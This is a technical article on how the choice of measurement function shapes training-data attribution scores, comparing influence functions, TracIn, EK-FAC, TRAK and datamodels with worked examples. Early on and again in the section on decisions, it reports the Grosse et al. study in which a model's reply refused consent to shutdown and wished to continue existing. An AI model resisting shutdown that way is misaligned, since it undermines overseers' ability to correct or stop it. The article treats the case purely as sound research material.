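# Choosing what to measure in training-data attribution

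## What attribution computes and where the measured quantity enters

Training-data attribution methods estimate how individual training examples changed a machine-learning model. Developers use them to find mislabelled data, to trace an unwanted output to the documents that contributed to it, and to select data for further training. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides every attribution problem into three questions: which model behaviour to explain, which training items to credit, and how to measure influence. Most of the survey is about the third question, and most of the methods it covers work for any behaviour, provided that someone has first defined a measurement function, often written φ, that turns the behaviour into a single number. Different choices of φ can lead to different training examples being ranked as most influential.

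*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives a well-known example. The prompt told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to being shut down. The reply refused and expressed a wish to continue existing. The measured quantity φ was the log-probability of that exact reply given the prompt. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential training passage was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes the same work in plain language.

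### From text to a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one real number, a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, Paris, Lyon and Rome, might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0 after the words "The capital of France is". Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

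The probability of a longer completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the log-probability of the completion is a sum over tokens. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, which may number in the billions, to make this loss small on the training text. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each parameter changes, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. If the three logits of the toy model are themselves its parameters, the gradient of log p(Paris) is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09), so log p(Paris) rises with the Paris logit and falls as either of the others increases.

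### The influence formula

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give the most general definition in *MAGIC*. Each training example i has a weight w_i, equal to 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. A learning algorithm A maps the list of weights w to trained parameters, and φ maps the parameters to a number. The composition f(w) = φ(A(w)) therefore maps the weights to the measurement, and the influence score of example i is the derivative of f with respect to w_i, evaluated with all weights equal to 1. φ can be almost any quantity, as long as this derivative exists. *Concept Influence* (2026) explicitly requires φ to be differentiable and gives the loss summed over a set of test items as an example.

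Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the classical statistical formula for this derivative into deep learning. The derivation assumes that the trained parameters θ* minimise the average training loss R, so that ∇R(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum,

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. If the parameters have moved by a small amount Δ, then ∇R is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for the movement gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). By the chain rule φ changes by ∇φ · Δ, and dividing by ε leaves the influence score:

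I_φ(z) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The right-hand factor describes how training on z would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian shrinks that movement in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples, and amplifies it in directions where it would not. The left-hand factor converts the resulting movement into a change in φ. With n training examples, adding a second copy of z changes φ by roughly I_φ(z)/n, and removing z changes it by roughly the same amount in the opposite direction.

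Large networks violate the assumptions because training stops short of a minimum and H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add a small constant to its diagonal. The score then approximates how the model would respond to the extra example if it were kept close to its current weights and outputs. This response may differ from the effect of full retraining.

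Sign conventions differ between papers. Here a positive score means that the example raises φ. If φ is the loss on a test item, a positive score marks a harmful example, so Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front when they list helpful ones. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) includes that minus sign in the definition. Deng and colleagues write the formula for removing an example, which flips the sign again, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, print it with no leading minus. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that the "most influential" examples may be those with the largest absolute scores or those with the most positive ones. One can check the sign of an unfamiliar implementation by scoring a training example against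 its own log-probability. The gradients of the loss and the log-probability are then exact opposites, so the minus signs cancel and the result must be positive under the convention used here.

### One gradient carries the whole choice

The measurement function appears in the formula only as ∇φ, so the Hessian and the training gradients do not depend on it. Koh and Liang therefore compute H⁻¹∇φ once and take its dot product with every training gradient. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), also stores the training gradients on disk, so a new query needs only one new gradient and a search. Grosse and colleagues found that, for their largest models, reading gradients from disk took longer than recomputing them, so they held the compressed gradients of dozens of queries in memory and passed over the training data once for all of them.

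Once an attribution method is set up, trying a second φ takes little extra compute, so there is little reason to report only the default. The exception is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom), which differentiates exactly through the entire training run. Each new φ therefore needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

The formula is also linear in φ. For any two measurement functions and any constants a and b,

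I_(aφ₁ + bφ₂)(z) = a I_φ₁(z) + b I_φ₂(z)

The toy model shows this in numbers. Suppose that each training example repeats the prompt about France and ends in one of the three tokens, and for simplicity let H be the identity matrix. The influence scores are then:

| Last token of the training example | φ = log p(Paris) | φ = log p(Lyon) | φ = log p(Paris) − log p(Lyon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.18 | −0.40 | 0.58 |
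| Lyon | −0.40 | 1.02 | −1.42 |
| Rome | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.42 |

The last column is the second minus the third. The Rome example lowers the log-probability of Paris and raises that of Lyon, because a training step towards Rome reduces the Paris logit much more than the Lyon logit. Whether this example "helped" therefore depends on which column is used.

Linearity means that an analyst can score a hundred prompts separately and then average the scores, or score two rival answers and subtract one score from the other. Rankings do not combine this way, so the top ten for a sum may include examples from neither of the separate top tens. Some common processing steps also break linearity. For example, Bergson can rescale each query gradient to unit length, so that a prompt with a small gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient.

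### Methods that estimate the scores

The simplest method drops the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single training step on example z with step size η. The step moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so φ changes by about −η ∇φ · ∇L(z). Summing this product over several saved checkpoints gives TracIn, the standard form of gradient similarity. On a small digit classifier, the one-step approximation correlated at 0.978 with actual changes in test loss. Using only a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

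EK-FAC keeps the curvature but compresses it. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the relevant block of the Hessian is MP by MP, far too large to invert. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each block from two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together (M by M) and one describing the gradients at its outputs (P by P). It then uses data to re-estimate the curvature along each of the resulting directions, which is the "eigenvalue correction" in its full name. EK-FAC is fitted once per model, and the same fit can be reused for every later φ. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only for the multilayer-perceptron layers, not for attention.

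TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, approximates the model's output, measured as log-odds, by a linear function of the parameters. Training can then be treated as logistic regression with gradients as inputs. TRAK shrinks these gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves their dot products, and computes scores with a known formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression. It then averages over models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. Because small scores are set to zero, TRAK scores are only approximately linear in φ.

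Datamodels use retraining instead of gradients. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data, records φ for each, and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts φ from which examples were present. The regression coefficients are the scores. Because the method never differentiates φ, it works as readily for accuracy or a human grade as for a log-probability, and the same saved models can be used for a new φ. Park and colleagues say the method requires tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, which is prohibitive for large models.

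### How researchers check the scores

The most direct check is a retraining test. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text rich in biosecurity material and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

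Park and colleagues generalised this idea into the linear datamodeling score. Choose many random subsets of the training data, retrain on each, and compute the actual φ. For each subset, predict φ by adding up the influence scores of the examples it contains. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none. On GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, Quirke and colleagues measured it with 400 retrained models and 50 test passages:

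| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE, which approximates differentiation through training in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, which also compresses gradients for storage | 0.184 |

These figures are for one φ, the loss on a test passage. Accuracy may differ for another φ, such as the difference between two answers, and a high score would not show that the loss was the right thing to measure.

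When retraining takes too much compute, researchers check whether a method retrieves examples they already know are relevant. Bergson includes a synthetic set of facts for this and reports how high the method ranks the documents that entail each fact.

BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, is a useful baseline. It scores a document by the tokens it shares with the query, giving more weight to tokens that are rare in the collection. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used, the score is just the sum of the shared tokens' rarity weights. BM25 uses only the query's text, so its ranking is the same whatever φ an analyst computes on that text. If a gradient method returns much the same list, φ may be picking up wording.

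Keyword and gradient methods usually rank training documents differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Between keyword and gradient methods, the accuracy was at most 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. In the cases they inspected, repeated prompt templates often caused the matches found by BM25, a keyword method. These results make it risky to filter the training data with BM25 before computing influence. Grosse and colleagues, who kept only the 10,000 best keyword matches for some queries, warned that such filtering hides cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common.

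### The decisions to make

For the shutdown case, Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of one reply to one prompt. That measurement involves five separate choices, each of which could have been made differently.

- Which inputs? They used a single prompt. Someone interested in how the model reacts to shutdown in general would need many.
- Which outputs? They took the whole reply, word for word. The alternatives include a few decisive tokens, or any reply that amounts to a refusal.
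- Which scalar? A log-probability is one option; others are the loss, the log-odds, the margin over the strongest rival, or a grade from a second model.
- Compared with what? The log-probability of a refusal also rises with anything that makes fluent first-person English more likely. Subtracting the log-probability of a consenting reply removes much of that shared part.
- Averaged how? A sum over tokens gives long replies more weight than a mean does, and the same problem returns when prompts differ in length or in the size of their gradients.

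## Deciding whether to explain a prediction or an error

In the shutdown case, Grosse and colleagues had no error to measure, because nobody had written down a correct reply. Where a correct answer does exist, an analyst can ask two different things about the same output. "Why did the model output this?" calls for a φ computed on the output the model gave. "Why is the model wrong here?" calls for a φ computed on the output it should have given. For a classifier with input x, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the simplest versions are

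φ_prediction = log p(ŷ | x)

φ_error = log p(y | x)

φ_error is the test loss with its sign reversed, so a positive score marks an example that helps the model get the answer right. When the model is right, ŷ and y are the same label and the two measurements coincide.

The usual names of measurement functions don't show whether they are being used to explain a prediction or an error. Deng and colleagues list negative log-likelihood as a common target for language models, but it can be used for either purpose, depending on which text the analyst puts into the formula. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct-class margin as its example of a measurement function. This margin is used to explain errors, since calculating it requires a correct class.

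### Work that measures each

Koh and Liang open their paper with the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" but measure the loss on the test item's true label. In their debugging study, they used this measure on a logistic regression trained on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who had not returned lowered the test loss, and the other three raised it. The model's coefficients were a much poorer guide, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking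 a patient as a child.

Most later work, including *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), kept the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* deliberately uses the loss on the label the model predicted instead, whether or not that label is correct. A retraining test supports these scores. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores cut the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1. On sentiment classification, the drops were 6.0 and 1.7 points, respectively.

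Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also explain the prediction, but they split up the score that enters the softmax. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a weight matrix W by a list of features f to give one score s_j per class. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖². At a stationary point the derivative with respect to W is zero:

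(1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂s_i) f_iᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W and multiplying by the features of a test input x gives

s_j(x) = Σ_i α_ij (f_i · f_x), where α_ij = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂s_ij

Each term is one training example's contribution to the score of class j, and the contributions sum exactly to that score, whereas influence scores estimate changes. With ordinary cross-entropy training, α_ij is positive for the example's own label and negative for every other class, so an example raises the score of its own class and lowers the others for any test input with similar features. Yeh and colleagues call the positive contributions excitatory and the negative ones inhibitory.

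A classifier of animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the method ranked the same four training images among the most inhibitory. These images had labels such as zebra or elephant but also showed antelopes, so training had taught the model to lower the antelope score in such scenes. This accounts for the low antelope score, but explaining why the model predicted deer would require looking at the deer score as well.

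To apply the method to a model that is already trained, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the model's outputs. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model may differ from the original, and that it is unclear how to trace influence through the earlier layers. Influence functions and TracIn avoid both problems.

### When the answers agree

If the model outputs a single number f and the error is ½(f − y)², the gradient of the error is (f − y)∇f. The residual f − y belongs to the example being explained, so it is the same for every training example. Measuring influence on the prediction or on the error therefore ranks the training examples in the same order by size, but the signs for the error depend on whether the prediction was too high or too low. Garima and colleagues suggest using TracIn to find "comparables" for a house, meaning the sales that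 informed its estimated price. They define a proponent as an example that reduces the loss, so the proponents are sales that raised the estimate if it was too low and lowered it if it was too high. Someone who wants to know which sales raised the estimate should therefore measure influence on the estimate rather than on the error.

Two classes behave in much the same way, because raising one probability lowers the other. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, prove that a training example's influences on the losses of the two labels always have opposite signs and a fixed ratio. Let p be the probability of the true label. Then

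I_error(z) = −((1 − p)/p) · I_other(z)

where I_other is the influence on the log-probability of the other label. If the model gives the true label 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9, every example's score on the truth is −9 times its score on the prediction. Koh and Liang's hospital model had two outcomes, so measuring the prediction would have singled out the same four children with their signs reversed.

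Garima and colleagues note that excitatory examples correspond to proponents when the model classifies the test item correctly, and to opponents when it does not. This reversal is easy to overlook. AIDE is ambiguous about which class its "supporters" support. Its formal definition uses the loss on the item's actual class, but for wrong predictions it advises checking the supporters for bad labels, which makes sense only if they support the predicted class.

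### When they part

With three or more classes, an example can lower the probability of the truth and of the prediction at once. Take probabilities of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), where the truth is class 1 and the model predicts class 2. Ignore curvature and treat the three logits as the parameters. A training example with the same input and label k then moves the logits in proportion to 1 − p(k) for class k and −p(j) for every other class j. The influence scores are:

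| Label of the training example | Log-probability of the truth | Log-probability of the prediction | Margin of truth over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | +0.98 | −0.32 | +1.30 |
| 2 (the prediction) | −0.32 | +0.38 | −0.70 |
| 3 (neither) | −0.12 | −0.42 | +0.30 |

The example labelled 2 moves the logits by (−0.2, +0.5, −0.3). This makes the wrong answer more probable and the right answer less probable, and both changes reduce the margin.

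The example labelled 3 changes the logits by (−0.2, −0.5, +0.7). A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and this step changes that logarithm by 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.08. The log-probability of the truth therefore changes by −0.2 + 0.08 = −0.12, and that of the prediction by −0.5 + 0.08 = −0.42. Both fall because the step shifts probability to class 3. The prediction falls more because a training step lowers the logit of each class other than the label in proportion to that class's current probability, and class 2 had the highest. The log-probability of the truth therefore rises by 0.30 relative to that of the prediction, even though the truth has become less probable.

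By test loss, this example is harmful, so an analyst who cleans data by deleting harmful examples would delete it. A step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction, which imitates deletion, changes the probabilities to about (0.202, 0.521, 0.277). This slightly lowers the test loss but increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.300 to 0.319. When there are more than two classes, asking why the model is wrong therefore involves two questions: why the true class has a low probability, which the test loss measures, and why another class has a higher one, which the margin measures.

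Even for a model with a single output, explaining predictions and explaining errors can give different results when effects are summed over many queries. Suppose that a model overestimates one house by 10 units and underestimates another by 10, and that a training example raises both estimates by 1. The sum of the predictions rises by 2, but the changes in squared error cancel to first order, so measuring total error would show no effect from this example. In classification, the residual acts as a weight. Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the test item's correct label. An item with p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.9. A sum of losses over a test set therefore mostly reflects the items the model gets wrong.

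When the residual is extremely close to zero, the loss has almost no gradient to explain. Yeh and colleagues computed loss-based influence for 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For more than 300 of them, every training image scored exactly zero. For more than 200 others, the largest score was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸, which is too small to trust numerically. Switching to the log-probability of the prediction does not help, because the prediction is usually correct in these cases, which makes the two measurements equivalent. The score before the softmax still has a usable gradient, so saturation of the loss is one reason to consider measurement functions other than log-probability.

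### Matching the question to the purpose

For debugging, it makes sense to start with the error, as in the hospital study. Searching for mislabelled data is a special case, where φ is the loss on a training example's own recorded label. A mislabelled example tends to have a strong influence on itself, since little else in the data supports its label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam classification dataset and found that checking emails in order of this self-influence uncovered the flips faster than checking those with the highest training loss. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues found over 80% of the altered labels in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking.

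The loss on the correct answer does little, though, to explain where a particular wrong answer came from. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, therefore took 1,592 factual prompts that an 8-billion-parameter language model completed incorrectly and searched its 365 million training passages for those that most supported the wrong completions. Many of the passages mentioned only one of the two names involved, or part of a name, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information. When the model named English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The loss on "French" would have given no particular reason to look for that notice. Both measurements are worth computing for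 a model with thousands of possible outputs.

An audit usually concerns what a model does, whether or not it is right. Garima and colleagues mention loan applications as a case where attribution could connect biased training data to biased predictions. When an applicant is refused, nobody learns whether they would have repaid the loan, so the error can't be computed, but the refusal can still be measured. An audit that compares error rates between groups, however, needs the true outcomes.

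A person affected by a decision also wants the prediction explained, but the raw influence ranking can explain it poorly. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, explain predicted labels and find that the most influential examples are often outliers or mislabelled items that affect the whole model. Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the five most helpful training images for each included only 4,869 distinct images. RelatIF divides each score by a measure of how much the example changes the model overall, which raises that number to more than 26,000. For a model that correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, while RelatIF returned Gasyukov and Tsarakov. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging the model may well prefer the first list.

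Nematov and colleagues also choose which training examples to show based on the purpose. They sort the examples into four groups by whether they support or oppose the output and whether they share its label. For a correct prediction, they show only supporters, from both classes. For an ambiguous prediction, they show supporters with the same label and opponents with the other label. For a wrong prediction, they show all four groups.

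### When there is no single correct output

Judging an output to be an error requires a reference answer, which may be wrong or only one of several good answers. Chang and colleagues found passages that supported the model's supposedly wrong answer for 28.5% of their 1,592 prompts. Many of these answers were correct. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset listed comedian, and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset listed Australia, though both countries have a Victoria Park. Another prompt was too vague to have a single right answer, since it asked which country "City" is in, and the dataset listed Finland.

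Measuring the loss on the reference answer makes good training data look harmful when the dataset records only one of several acceptable answers. Suppose that classes 1 and 2 in the three-class example are both acceptable, but the dataset records only class 1. The training example labelled 2 scores −0.32 on the recorded answer, because it moves probability to class 2. If φ is instead the logarithm of the summed probabilities of classes 1 and 2, the same example scores +0.18.

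That repair works when someone can list the acceptable answers. Nobody can list them for a story, a piece of advice or a reply to a shutdown notice, so the loss on any single reference text partly measures how closely the model's phrasing matches the reference author's. The log-probability of the model's own output is still well defined. To study an error in that output, an analyst can write a corrected version and measure the difference in log-probability between the two, as Contrastive Error Attribution does for generated text, but what counts as the error then depends on the correction.

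## Choosing between loss, log-probability, log-odds and margin

After choosing which answer to study, an analyst has to express the model's support for it as a number. Let y be that answer, a single class or token, with logit s_y and probability p. The usual candidates are:

loss = −log p

log-probability = log p

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

margin = s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j

The loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so the choice is among three quantities. The log-probability and the log-odds rank training examples identically for a single query, but they can give opposite rankings when summed over several queries. The margin can give a different ranking from both, even for a single query.

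### The three gradients

Under the softmax, log p = s_y − log Σ_j exp(s_j). Its derivative is 1 − p with respect to the logit s_y, and −p_j with respect to the logit s_j of a rival j.

For the log-odds, 1 − p is the combined probability of all the rivals. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

log-odds = s_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(s_j)

Here the derivative is 1 with respect to the logit of y, and −p_j/(1 − p) with respect to the logit of a rival. Multiplying these by 1 − p gives back the derivatives of the log-probability, so

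∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇ log-odds

Reversing both signs shows that the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. By the chain rule, the same holds for gradients with respect to the model's parameters. At p = 0.999, the cross-entropy gradient is a thousandth the size of the log-odds gradient, and it vanishes as p approaches 1.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits cannot vanish in the same way. Its length always lies between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. The parameter gradient could still be small if the parameters barely affect the logits.

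The margin has the simplest gradient: 1 for the logit of y, −1 for the strongest rival and 0 for everything else. In the toy model of Paris, Lyon and Rome, the gradients for the answer "Paris" are:

| Quantity | Paris logit | Lyon logit | Rome logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Log-odds | 1 | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| Margin | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The log-odds is a smoothed version of the margin, because log Σ exp is a smoothed maximum. With two classes they are equal. With K classes the log-odds is lower than the margin by at most log(K − 1), which is about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The gap matters when the remaining probability is spread over many other tokens. If the correct token y has probability 0.4 and the next most likely token has 0.1, the margin is log 4 = 1.39 but the log-odds is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The margin is positive when y is the model's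 top choice, but the log-odds is positive only when y is more likely than all the other tokens together.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Park and colleagues call their log-odds a "margin function", and Wang and colleagues use "correct-class margin" for a quantity that their appendix defines as the negative log-odds.

### One query with a one-token answer

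The influence formula depends on φ only through ∇φ, so replacing log p with the log-odds multiplies every training example's score by the same positive number, 1/(1 − p), and leaves the ranking unchanged. Using p itself, or any other increasing function of p, also preserves the ranking, and using the loss only reverses the signs. An analyst who wants the top documents behind a single one-token answer therefore gains nothing in principle by switching.

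An exception arises when p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The loss gradient then becomes exactly zero and the ranking disappears, as happened with many of the CIFAR-10 images in the representer-point study. The log-odds can still give a ranking in such cases, but only if the code never computes 1 − p by subtraction. Summing exp(s_j) directly over the rivals, with the usual rescaling to avoid overflow, keeps the value finite.

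The linear datamodeling score also depends little on this choice, because ranking retrained models by p, log p or log-odds gives the same order. With one retrained model per subset, a one-token query gets the same score under all three. Park and colleagues averaged the outputs of five models per subset before ranking the averages, which can introduce small differences because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average.

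The margin points in a different direction from the other two gradients, so it can reorder examples. Suppose that the toy model's training data contains a document that completes the sentence about France with "Paris" once, another that completes it with "Lyon" once, and a third that states "Rome" twice. If the repeated document's gradient is twice as long, the influence scores are:

| Training document | Log-probability of Paris | Log-odds of Paris | Margin of Paris |
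|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, once | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Lyon, once | −0.40 | −1.19 | −1.42 |
| Rome, twice | −0.49 | −1.46 | −0.84 |

The Rome document does the most harm when measured by log-probability or log-odds, but the Lyon document does the most harm when measured by margin, because only Lyon is close to overtaking Paris. In the earlier three-class example, one training example even lowered the probability of the true class while raising its margin.

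### Adding up queries or tokens

The factor 1 − p varies from query to query, so it acts as the weight described earlier for summed losses. Suppose a model answers one question with p = 0.99 and another with p = 0.5. Training example A influences only the first answer's log-odds, by 3, and example B influences only the second's, by 1. A's influence is larger than B's on the summed log-odds (3 to 1) but smaller on the summed log-probabilities (0.03 to 0.5).

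Either order can be right, depending on the goal. B is better for reducing average test loss, since the first answer has almost no loss left to remove. If the goal is to find which data taught the model these two facts, A is better, because the log-probability gives almost no weight to whatever the model has learned best.

The same problem arises for the tokens of a longer completion, and the result depends on whether the analyst computes log-odds for the whole completion or for each token. A completion of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability p of about 0.005. Because 1 − p is about 0.995, the log-odds of the whole completion has almost the same gradient as its log-probability. Computing log-odds for each token and adding the results instead divides each token's log-probability gradient by 1 − p_t, where p_t is that token's probability.

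### Changing the loss on the training examples

The influence formula also contains the gradient of the training example's loss, and the (1 − p) identity applies to it too. Yu and colleagues tested a change to this gradient alone. They computed it from either cross-entropy or the negative log-odds of each token, and always used the log-odds of a one-token answer as the measurement function. For EK-FAC, they estimated the curvature from cross-entropy in both cases.

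They then removed the highest-ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX, a dataset for tracing facts to training text, and retrained. At the largest removal budget, using log-odds gradients increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, and from 7% to 23% for a plain gradient dot product. For the last two methods, the scores also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. That step changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so most of the gain came from the log-odds. Results on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which the same paper builds from invented facts, also favor log-odds.

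This is surprising because the derivation determines which training-side gradient to use. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so an extra copy of the document would add its cross-entropy to the training loss. A likely explanation is that the scores use gradients from the finished model, which predicts a memorised fact confidently. The cross-entropy gradient on the tokens that state the fact is then close to zero, even if those tokens drove large updates earlier in training. Removing the document from training would remove those early updates too. Using log-odds gradients partly compensates for leaving them out of the score, but the score then no longer estimates the effect of slightly increasing the document's weight in the training loss.

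These experiments are therefore evidence about how to score training documents. They do not compare two measurement functions, and for their one-token queries most of the methods would have produced the same ranking with either function.

### Why datamodels and TRAK avoid the loss

The linear regression behind a datamodel works only if an example contributes about the same amount whichever other examples are there. Suppose that ten training images each add 1 to the log-odds of a test image's label, which would otherwise be −2:

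| Images present | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

Each image adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, so a fixed coefficient of 1 per image fits. No fixed coefficient fits the log-probability, because the first two images add 1.43 in total and the last five add about 0.05 in total. Probability has the same problem, since it flattens near 0 and 1.

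Influence functions have the same problem when the effects are large. With all ten images present, each has an influence of only 0.0003 on the log-probability. Their sum predicts that removing all ten would lower it by 0.003, but it actually falls by 2.13. The ranking of the images would still be correct, but the predicted effect would be too small by a factor of more than 600.

The effects of real training images need not add up this neatly in log-odds either. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) chose the margin partly by ruling out alternatives. One was to score each image 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. This score discards the model's confidence and suits least-squares regression badly. More than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were also classified correctly by all the models they trained or by none, which leaves a regression no variation to explain for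 those images.

To choose among the remaining options, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one random subset of the training data and tested whether each image's outputs followed a normal distribution, as ordinary least squares ideally assumes. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, probability or loss, but the results for the margin were consistent with normality. They call this test a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Since all 200 models saw the same data, it measures random noise in the outputs and cannot show whether the outputs are linear in the training data. Better evidence is that the finished datamodels, fitted to margins, predicted the average outputs of newly trained models with a correlation above 0.99.

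Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, offer a theoretical reason to expect linearity. They treat φ as a function of which examples are present and split it into a constant, a part that adds up over single examples, and parts that depend on combinations of two or more. The best linear predictor misses exactly the combination parts. To bound these, they draw two random training sets whose membership has correlation ρ, and define the noise stability h as the average product of the two values of φ, divided by the average of φ². The share of φ² that a linear predictor misses is then at most

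(1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

If φ hardly changes between two overlapping training sets, the noise stability h is close to 1 and a linear fit must be good. With the margin as φ, about 44% of 1,000 test images had a noise stability above 0.9. Images with margins near zero, where the model is close to changing its answer, had low stability and a worse linear fit.

This supports the margin less than it appears to. The bound holds for any φ, including the loss, so it does not by itself favour one measurement over another. A constant also counts as a linear function, so an image whose margin is always large can have high stability even if the linear predictor explains little of how that margin varies. The theory gives the weakest guarantee for images near the decision boundary, which are often the ones an analyst cares about.

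### TRAK's output function

TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct class for a further reason. If f is the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and the cross-entropy loss becomes

L = log(1 + exp(−f))

This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes the model has, so Park and colleagues can linearise f alone and keep the function from f to the loss exact. Otherwise they would need to treat each pair of classes as a separate problem, or about a million problems for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The resulting scores contain a factor 1 − p_i for each training example i, which is the slope of the loss with respect to f. Multiplying by it converts log-odds gradients into cross-entropy gradients. Yu and colleagues obtained their log-odds version of TRAK by removing this factor.

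TRAK's appendix describes choosing f as linearising as much of the model as possible without going too far. Park and colleagues think setting f equal to the loss goes too far because the loss is highly non-linear. A loss that is linear in the parameters has no curvature and no minimum, so it describes training poorly. They also warn that no additive attribution method can predict φ well if φ is not close to linear in the training examples. For a one-token query, this limits predictions of size more than predictions of rank, because a curved but increasing function of a linear score preserves the order.

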